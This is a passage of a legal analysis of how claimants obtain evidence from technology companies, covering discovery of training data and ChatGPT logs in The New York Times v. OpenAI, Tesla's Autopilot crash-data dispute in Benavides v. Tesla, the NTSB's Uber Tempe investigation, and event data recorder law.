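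Regulators also have trouble getting internal records. As part of an investigation into the shooting, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, which Lee describes as the chat logs and the company's records of its decision not to report the user. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October, more than eight months after the shooting, that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

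## Training data and millions of user conversations: The New York Times v. OpenAI

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT and related products. Although this is a copyright suit, it matters to injured people because it shows in unusual detail how a court can give an opponent access to a large AI company's records. By September 2026 experts for both sides had drawn on OpenAI's training data and more than 100 million of its users' conversations.

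Other publishers have brought similar suits, which the court handles together. They are the owners of the New York Daily News and seven other papers, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, The Intercept, and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The Center publishes Mother Jones, the magazine that printed the Tumbler Ridge chats. District Judge Sidney Stein presides in Manhattan, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery.

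The publishers want to prove that OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT repeats those articles to users, which the parties call regurgitation. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Stein had not ruled on that defence by 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

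### A room in San Francisco

In February 2024 The Times asked OpenAI for a complete list of its training data and for documents on how it had used Times articles. At a hearing that September, OpenAI's lawyer told Wang that the company had no tools to search the datasets efficiently and that searching them would take either side a very long time. OpenAI instead offered a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers could inspect the data on OpenAI's laptops. Wang ordered the parties to set it up. Much of this history comes from a July 2026 motion for sanctions against OpenAI, filed by the publishers under the name News Plaintiffs (2026). The motion is one side's account, though it quotes many transcripts and orders.

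The room is an example of structured access, in which outsiders inspect a system under controlled conditions without receiving a copy. OpenAI also provided two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, so the publishers could run larger searches. Structured access is a good answer to the trade-secret objection because the data never leaves its owner, but the owner also controls the visitors' working conditions. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some software they had sent in advance and had shut down searches in progress.

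On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines. The publishers told the court that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the data since the start of November. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names, so the publishers could not use it to determine where their articles had been used to build the models. They said they would have to redo a week's work, but had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

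OpenAI blames the publishers in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running account on its website. It says they had asked for a change to the machine's set-up. The change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, where, in OpenAI's view, the publishers should not have been storing their searches. OpenAI maintains that "no actual data was lost" because the publishers could run the searches again.

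The two sides disagree more about fault than about what happened. OpenAI is right that the training data survived, but a party that pays experts by the hour loses money when they have to start over. Anyone negotiating a similar inspection arrangement should insist on backups and on written notice before the host changes a machine.

### What text matching finds and misses

After the loss, the publishers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. The parties spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. One method looked for the publishers' web addresses among the recorded sources of the training documents, and the other looked for six-word sequences that appeared in both an article and a training document.

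Software finds such sequences by moving a six-word window along the article one word at a time, so an 800-word article yields 795 overlapping sequences. A few matches could come from a stock phrase or from a quotation that many newspapers printed. Several hundred matches in the same order almost certainly mean that the dataset contains a copy of the article.

A search by web address misses articles reposted on another site, and it doesn't work if the developer has removed the addresses from the dataset. The six-word search catches reposts but is less reliable when the text has been edited, because changing one word can stop six sequences from matching. Neither method detects paraphrases or translations. A match shows only that the text was in the dataset. To estimate how much the text influenced a particular answer, an expert would need the weights and the attribution methods that Dehghantanha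 and Homayoun describe.

The number of articles counted as copied depends heavily on the expert's threshold. In September 2026 the publishers asked for summary judgment, a decision by the judge without a trial. According to the trade publication PPC Land, The Times and the Daily News group sought it only for articles that passed a strict test. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences had to appear in the copy, and the two texts had to share a run of 16 words. The publishers would leave the closer calls to a jury. Across all the publishers, the suits cover 10.8 million works. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts say it used 6.3 million of them in training, which leaves about 4.5 million with no evidence of copying.

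These methods suit a publisher, which has an archive to compare with the training data. A family that suspects a chatbot learned a dangerous way of discussing suicide does not know which sentences to look for. The family would do better to ask for the developer's own tests and the examples used in fine-tuning.

### The order to stop deleting chats

While the parties argued over training data, OpenAI was keeping conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deleting them or compressing them for long-term storage. The Times had written in January 2024 to remind the company of its duty to preserve ChatGPT's output, and a year later the publishers asked the court for an order. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, including chats that users had chosen to delete.

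Wang gave a reason in an order issued three days later, the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). She had asked the parties to imagine a user who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times paywall, then heard about the lawsuit and deleted the evidence. If such users delete more of their chats than other people do, the surviving logs will understate the copying. The concern is reasonable, but nobody had yet measured whether these users deleted more. OpenAI accused the publishers of "unsupported speculation about what might exist" when they had not begun to analyse the existing logs.

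OpenAI's stronger objection concerned its users. A person who deletes a conversation about an illness has no part in a newspaper copyright dispute and has good reason to expect the conversation to be erased. The company also said it could not keep only the relevant chats because it could not identify them. OpenAI (2025) continued to oppose the publishers' request in a brief of 23 May. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, declared under oath the same day that searching a large set of logs for specific content would require a custom-built system.

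Stein refused to overturn the order on 26 June after an hours-long tutorial on generative AI, Law360 reported. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September under an agreement between the parties, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved.

### Why the court ordered 20 million conversations

The publishers' demands shrank considerably before Wang ordered anything, then grew again when they learned of other collections.

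| Conversations | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | May 2025 | The publishers demanded them, according to OpenAI |
| 120 million | Summer 2025 | The publishers asked for a sample covering December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI objected to the cost |
| 20 million | November 2025 | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample size it had itself proposed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026 |
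| 88 million | March 2026 | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce older chats, from before it filtered out copied text |

OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million chats because its costs would rise with each additional chat. The publishers accepted this as a first step, but OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) offered to search for word sequences itself and pass on the chats that matched. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy argument "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

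In an *Order* of 7 November, Wang had already directed OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, and in December she declined to reconsider. She reasoned that chats without any newspaper text are relevant too, because a fair use defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. The whole sample also lets an expert calculate how often copying occurs, which is impossible from the matches alone. That rate matters because twenty copied passages would be alarming in a thousand conversations but trivial in a billion.

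Wang accepted that the users' privacy concerns were "sincere". To address them, she relied on the protective order, the removal of identifying details, and the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million. She also suggested that OpenAI had damaged its own position, writing that it should not have spent time and money de-identifying the full sample if it had never meant to produce all of it.

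OpenAI appealed to Stein, arguing in its December filing (OpenAI, 2025) that no federal trial court had ever ordered a disclosure of private personal information on this scale, and that such a disclosure could not satisfy the proportionality rule. The company estimated that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. It also argued that the people who wrote them were not parties and had no practical chance to object, and that a less intrusive method was available. The argument is serious because a search by OpenAI would have exposed far fewer people, although the publishers would have had to trust their opponent to choose the evidence.

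Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a decision about the disclosure of wiretapped calls, but Stein found the privacy interest weaker in this case because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. His reasoning on privacy could help many claimants, since it applies to nearly any chat log that a company keeps.

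The publishers and Wang also pointed to Anthropic, which had produced five million of its users' exchanges to music publishers suing over song lyrics. OpenAI replied that another company's willingness to do this set no precedent. It added that Anthropic's records were single prompts with their answers, whereas OpenAI's were whole conversations, which reveal much more about the user. That difference is real, but it also makes Anthropic's format less useful to some injured people. Single exchanges would be enough to count copied lyrics, but nearly useless for showing how a chatbot reinforced a delusion over several hundred messages.

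### De-identification as a safeguard

De-identification removes or masks details that could reveal who a person is. In November, OpenAI (2025) warned Stein about the limits of de-identification, citing Paul Ohm's 2010 article on the failures of anonymisation. In one of Ohm's examples, AOL published about 20 million search queries in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified one of the searchers, a woman in Georgia, from her queries.

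AOL put its data on the open web, while the ChatGPT logs went to lawyers and experts who face penalties if they misuse them. That lowers the risk that users will be identified but does not remove it, because people often tell a chatbot their job, town and diagnosis in the same conversation. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it remains unclear how thoroughly OpenAI de-identified the logs. The sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and chats by business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise.

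Redacting too much can make logs hard to use as evidence. OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. It had made them with an AI tool modified for the purpose. Wang called the number "mind boggling" and the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say it still masked some of their names and web domains, which made searching harder. In an injury case, the same kind of tool might hide the name of a drug or a weapon.

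De-identifying the conversations seems to have been manageable. Monaco estimated that 20 million would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it, or about four days of labour. That excludes computing costs, which are redacted in the public filing.

### The 88 million older chats and what the logs showed

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations from before the company introduced a filter against regurgitation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that her order was short and that she promised to explain her reasons later. OpenAI also had to hand over parts of its president's journal.

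The figure matches two collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, that OpenAI had assembled for its own tests. The older chats are valuable because they record what the product did before the company added this safeguard. A claimant hurt by a model that the developer later fixed has the same reason to ask for early logs. Neither collection includes chats in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages to answer a question, so the publishers depend almost entirely on the sample of 20 million chats for that part of the case.

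OpenAI fought to withhold the sample of 20 million chats but now relies on it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the company's expert found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation in the sample, a rate of 0.00012%. It reports that the experts for The Times and the Daily News group found almost the same rate, 0.00011%. The two longest verbatim passages it mentions are 29 and 43 words long.

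This is good evidence that ordinary users rarely received long copied passages from the model. OpenAI could not have shown this as well if it had handed over only the matching chats. The rate still implies about 1,200 cases per billion conversations, and ChatGPT's users have had many billions. Measuring verbatim copying also doesn't address the publishers' separate complaint about answers built from freshly retrieved articles.

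Both sides also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. In a second study, he used over 9,400 hostile prompts to try to extract 19 articles, and recovered 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for three of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts, and their tests included models that the public cannot use. OpenAI says they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of their clients' articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those. Such tests measure what a model can be made to produce rather than what users actually received, which the logs record.

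### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. They make two main accusations.

The publishers first allege that OpenAI spent two years hiding its ability to search its own records. They say the company began an internal programme called Project Giraffe in 2022 to study regurgitation, that its staff built tools that could find the publishers' articles in training data, and that by June 2023 they had a de-identified collection of 78 million chats. The publishers say they learned the full extent of this only in April 2026, when they questioned Monaco a second time. By then he had signed five declarations on OpenAI's behalf. Large parts of his testimony are blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot fully compare it with his earlier statements.

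In the court's one relevant finding, Wang ruled that Monaco had been unprepared for his first deposition and that repeated objections by OpenAI's lawyers had impeded it, according to Law360's *In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. She did not find that he or the company had lied. Ian Crosby, lead counsel for The Times, makes that accusation in The Times's own report on its lawsuit, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

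OpenAI's position on Giraffe has some merit. A tool that tests a prepared collection of chats may not help search billions of compressed ones, and the company told Wang that the project addressed a different but closely related question. OpenAI has more trouble explaining the 78 million chats. In May 2026 it said that they had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, its lawyers had spent months warning that privacy would be endangered by handing over data that the publishers could already have opened.

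The second accusation is that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations that it had a duty to keep. The publishers say it compressed logs at least 24 times, tens of billions of logs in total. They also say it destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, and billions of chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save. Compression is much less serious than deletion, because OpenAI can still retrieve compressed chats. Its own estimates for the sample of 20 million chats included the expense of decompressing them.

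The publishers also say that OpenAI let some of the chats chosen for the sample disappear and replaced them with others. They say the replacements make up 10% of the sample and were needed partly because of deletions and partly because of a "processing error" that affected 731,402 chats. This probably matters little for measuring verbatim copying, because the missing chats would have needed roughly ten times the overall rate of copying to double the total. It could matter more for chats that used live web pages, which the publishers say are underrepresented as a result of the replacements.

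They ask the court for these remedies:

- a ban on OpenAI's use of the 20 million sample for any purpose
- a finding that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of their articles
- a ban on any argument to the contrary
- an instruction telling the jury that these findings are binding
- payment of their legal and expert costs for the disputed discovery

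The publishers rely on several legal grounds, partly because an adverse inference for lost electronic records requires proof of intent. They argue that a different part of Rule 37 lets a judge punish even a negligent violation of a court order, which is one reason to seek an explicit preservation order early. They also invoke the court's inherent power to punish bad faith. That power is a weaker basis for a complaint about lost data, because the committee that drafted the current rule on electronic records wrote that the rule excludes reliance on it.

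The publishers seem more likely to win costs and some limit on OpenAI's use of the sample than the proposed finding. It would be odd for a judge to declare regurgitation "substantial and systematic" when the publishers' own experts found so little verbatim regurgitation, unless OpenAI's deletions turn out to have been deliberate and highly selective.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In its August response, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It also argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and portrayed routine discovery practices as misconduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI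 Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright suits, reported that Wang told the parties in July to propose a schedule for their remaining briefs. The motion was still pending on 4 September. Neither the site's coverage to mid-October nor OpenAI's own chronology, which runs to 30 October, includes a decision, so the accusations of concealment and unlawful deletion remain allegations.

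### What an injured individual could reuse

An individual can borrow several of the publishers' methods at modest cost. One is to request the results of tests the company has already run. Much of the publishers' strongest material came from OpenAI's internal tests rather than from their own searches in San Francisco. A family could ask for every evaluation of how the model handled suicidal users, along with the chats the company used for each one. Under Rule 30(b)(6), a party can also list topics and question a witness whom the company must prepare on them. The topics can include which search tools exist, who has used them and what those searches found.

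A request to preserve logs is also much easier to defend when it concerns only one person. An order to preserve a named user's accounts, with their safety flags and version records, affects almost nobody else, unlike Wang's order, which affected millions of people outside the case. The claimant should seek the order immediately. The publishers waited four months for theirs, long enough for the data in OpenAI's 30-day tables to be replaced four times.

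An injured person may need far fewer than 20 million chats to show a pattern across users. The publishers were looking for something that occurred about once in 800,000 conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its active users in a given week have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 100,000 users active that week would include about 150 such people. The smaller request would be cheaper, but these people's conversations would be among the most private OpenAI holds, so a judge might allow only one expert to read them.

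Claimants elsewhere can cite Stein's ruling, although judges in other courts do not have to follow it. They can also point out that OpenAI has already de-identified tens of millions of chats, which makes it hard for the company to call the task impossible. They cannot get the chats themselves, because the protective order confines them to the copyright litigation.

Only a wealthy claimant could have done the rest. By July 2026 the publishers had filed at least fourteen motions and attended eleven hearings over this evidence, and had flown lawyers and experts across the country. The Times alone has spent more than $28 million on its suits against AI companies, including one against Perplexity, according to the Free Speech Center. The Times first asked for training records in February 2024 and received a workable set of conversations almost two years later.

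The size of the claim also helped to justify the effort. US copyright law allows at least $750 for each infringed work, and the publishers want each article counted separately. If The Times won on all six million of its articles, the minimum would be about $4.5 billion. A judge weighing proportionality can accept an expensive search when that much is at stake. A suit over one death is worth far less in money, and its lawyers usually get paid only if they win. The families suing OpenAI in California's coordinated proceeding could share the cost of experts and a common set of logs. Someone suing alone would probably have to rely on the records of a single account and whatever tests the company had already run.

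## Driving data after fatal crashes: a Tesla lawsuit and a federal investigation

When a car with automated driving features kills someone, the car's own computers usually hold some of the evidence. The manufacturer may have a fuller copy on its servers. In the United States, relatives can sue to get this data, as they did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In a few cases, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates the crash and publishes its findings. It did so after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

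### What the Tesla recorded

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

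After a crash, a Tesla of this kind gathers data from its cameras and other systems into a package the company calls a snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), now public, describes what happens next. The car compresses the package and sends it to Tesla. The company's system unpacks it, spreads the files across several servers, and indexes them by numbers identifying the car's Autopilot computer and the trip. Tesla can then make an augmented video showing what the software detected and planned to do.

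McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2025), which drew on the trial transcripts. The Washington Post investigation *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion. This routine process left Tesla with the only copy that the car could not overwrite.

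### What Tesla told the police and the family

The Florida Highway Patrol kept the car's computers. About two months after the crash, its investigator, Corporal David Riso, took two of them to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. They were the computer that ran the central screen and the Autopilot control unit, which held the snapshot. A technician copied data from the central screen's computer onto Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted.

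The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Powering on the unit was risky because it starts automatic processes, such as software updates, in the memory that holds the evidence, according to Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the claimants.

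Benavides Leon's sister Neima sued on behalf of the estate in April 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. From May 2023 the claimants asked Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla produced footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs. It said it had searched its servers under both identification numbers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car never sent one.

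In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further logs and augmented video that existed. The two sides could not agree on how to put this in writing, and in May Tesla told the court it had nothing more. Tesla later argued that it could not have disobeyed an order because none had been formally issued. A claimant who wins a ruling at a hearing should get it in writing, even if that takes another hearing.

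### The recovery

In August 2024, while preparing for trial without the snapshot, the claimants obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol. They enlisted a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. Greentheonly objected strongly, and after long negotiations Tesla agreed to let him examine the data himself.

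That October, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he opened a forensic copy of the unit's memory, an exact duplicate that can be searched without changing the original. Within minutes he found the crash data, which was marked for deletion but still readable. He also found a record that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Deleted files often survive because a computer may drop its reference to a file long before it reuses the space.

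The claimants were lucky that the police had kept the units for five years and that nothing had overwritten the relevant memory. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not repeat the recovery on a car that crashed today, because Tesla has tightened its controls on crash data.

### What the data showed

In the augmented video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, it would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The claimants also said that logs Tesla had produced late showed the car's radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away. The earlier detection is much more useful to them because a driver reaching for the floor could do little with a two-second warning, but might at least have started to brake with four seconds.

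By the time the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), some of the most important facts were undisputed. The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. It sounded no alarm about them and never applied the emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision, with only a visual alert.

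Tesla's older records showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of ownership. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to the feature. Data from the crash alone could not have shown this pattern, so a claimant who suspects a design fault should also ask for the driver's earlier logs.

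Both sides thought the video helped them. Tesla's lawyer told the jury it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The claimants' lawyer replied that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The data could not show whether the design was defective. Moore had acknowledged before trial that he had never said conclusively that automatic braking should have triggered, and the parties disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled it. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

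### Negligence, not concealment

The claimants asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or to declare Autopilot defective. They accused the company of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. Tesla admitted it had the data all along, but called its failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, later told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" and the victim of a "ridiculous perfect storm".

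In April 2025 Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but did not find that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the claimants' reasonable costs for obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video, including lawyers' and experts' fees. Some of the testimony is still hard to reconcile with a simple search failure. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its central database. Tesla says the claimants' own experts confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted.

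Bloom also saw little harm to the claimants' case, because they had all the data three months before trial. This follows from the usual test for severe sanctions, but it means that claimants who recover missing evidence themselves can no longer show much harm. If they fail to recover it, they may be unable to prove that it existed.

A harsher ruling, an October 2025 finding of "willful" violations, appears to come from a different Florida lawsuit, which CleanTechnica (2025) describes. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes that finding to the Benavides judge. In that other lawsuit, Tesla produced 123,000 pages of testing documents four days before the sanctions hearing, nearly two years after the orders it was found to have disregarded.

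### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury put the claimants' losses at $129 million, made up of $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately.

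Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused the claimants' offer to settle the case for $60 million. Angulo and Neima Benavides told the Post that they had rejected a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know how Tesla had behaved. If either settlement had gone through, there would have been no public trial, and far less of the evidence would probably be public.

Tesla blames the data dispute for much of the verdict. Bloom ruled during the trial that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the claimants argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla says this made the trial about a cover-up that the judge had not found. It has a point, because a jury can easily treat a bad search for data as an admission. Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, told the press that she thought the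 jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. But two specialists in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) emphasised poor driver monitoring and Tesla's failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those three states asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed its own brief for Tesla the same month, and in August it listed the appeal as pending.

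### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The NTSB had the car's logs and sensor data, video of the operator, and help from the engineers who built the system. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash. Lidar, listed in the table, is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

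| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9.9 | The car begins to accelerate from 35 mph because the speed limit has risen |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her as an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary |
| 4.2 | The system classifies her as a vehicle, still stationary |
| 3.9 | It predicts that this vehicle will continue along the next lane |
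| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | It predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
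| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car starts to slow down and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors had therefore detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software mishandled the detections. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

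Uber had added the one-second delay, called action suppression, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. During that second, the system checked the hazard while the operator was supposed to respond. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car was designed to sound an alarm and slow only gradually.

The raw logs would have shown the car doing almost nothing for a second. Investigators needed the design records and Uber's engineers to learn that this was deliberate. An outside expert with only the logs might reasonably have suspected a slow computer or a failed brake command, and a lawyer relying on that expert would then have pursued the wrong fault.

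Volvo's help was also valuable. Uber had disabled the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the factory braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results deserve some caution because Volvo was testing its own product, but few families could have commissioned such simulations.

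The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It cited Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of test cars as further factors.

### The board's terms

The NTSB relies on a party system, in which it can invite organisations to join an investigation if their staff, activities or products were involved in the accident and they can supply people with useful technical knowledge. Uber was a party to the Tempe investigation. The board's rules exclude anyone who represents claimants or insurers, and a party may not send a lawyer as its representative. Parties also agree not to release information from the investigation without permission.

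After a Tesla driver died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Tesla published details from the car's logs while the investigation was under way. According to Tesla's statement, quoted in the trade magazine ISHN, the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel for six seconds before the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board responded by removing Tesla as a party to the investigation, although Tesla said it had left by choice. The driver's family had no role in the investigation that would have let them check or answer Tesla's account.

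The board normally publishes a docket of factual material before it reaches its conclusions. ISHN noted that the dockets on Mountain View and another fatal Autopilot crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, contained no analysis or findings of cause. Families can read a docket at the same time as the public.

Federal law forbids using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board report as evidence in a damages suit over a matter the report mentions. The claimants in *Benavides* wanted to use the board's report on the death of Joshua Brown, who was killed in 2016 while using Autopilot, to show that Tesla had known of the danger. Judge Bloom's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) allowed evidence of the crash itself and the factual reports of individual investigators, but not the board's report or recommendations.

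The claimants replied that the ban covered only lawsuits over the accident a report describes. Bloom disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Reconsideration* (2025). She reasoned that a "matter" could also be a suspected design defect, and she refused to separate the report's facts from its opinions. A court can therefore bar a family from using the board's findings about someone else's crash, even when those findings show the manufacturer had received a warning.

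The ban has a good rationale. If a report could decide a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, companies and claimants would have a strong motive to influence its wording, and companies might be much less candid with investigators. Excluding claimants is harder to defend, since a manufacturer facing a lawsuit has just as large a stake in the outcome. The board accepts the manufacturer's conflict of interest because it needs the manufacturer's engineers, but a family's independent expert might know just as much.

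### What a family gains and loses

A family pays nothing for an NTSB investigation. The board can subpoena records, and a lawyer can use its published facts to decide which documents to request and which engineers to question. But the family can't direct the inquiry and may have to wait for access to wreckage the board is holding.

A family may also have to decide whether to settle before it knows what happened. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber within two weeks of her death. The board's preliminary report came out two months later, and the full timeline only in November 2019. The family therefore negotiated without knowing about the one-second delay, though they may have had good reasons to settle quickly and Uber may have paid generously.

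Sometimes the findings favour the manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes how a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. Such a finding could save the woman's relatives years of litigation against the wrong defendant.

Most families will never have an NTSB investigation to draw on. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and the agency investigates only a small number of these crashes. Other official sources tend to be less detailed. For example, the crash reports that manufacturers file with the federal road-safety regulator are often heavily redacted.

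### Event data recorders and who owns their contents

Nearly every new car sold in the US has an event data recorder, usually part of the computer that controls the airbags. It continuously records data, keeping only the most recent few seconds, and saves them when it senses a crash. Federal rules do not require carmakers to install a recorder, but any they install must save the car's speed and accelerator and brake use for the five seconds before a crash, among other data. In December 2024 the regulator adopted a rule extending the period to 20 seconds for future vehicles, with ten readings per second instead of two.

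Carmakers must also make sure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, so that an expert can extract the data without the manufacturer's help. The claimants in *Benavides* had no such guarantee for the Autopilot snapshot, which contained far more information than the standard recorder. That recorder would have shown that McGee was pressing the accelerator, but not that the car had detected a pedestrian.

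Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the person leasing it. Others generally need that person's consent or a court's authorisation to access it, with exceptions for emergency medical care, federal safety investigations and some research.

This protects drivers from casual searches by insurers and the police, but it does little for someone hit by another person's car. In Key Largo, the owner was McGee, and even he had no right under the act to the copy on Tesla's servers, because the act covers only the recorder. An injured person's lawyer should ask the owner and the insurer at once to preserve the whole car, since after a serious crash the insurer often takes ownership and sells the wreck, sometimes within weeks.

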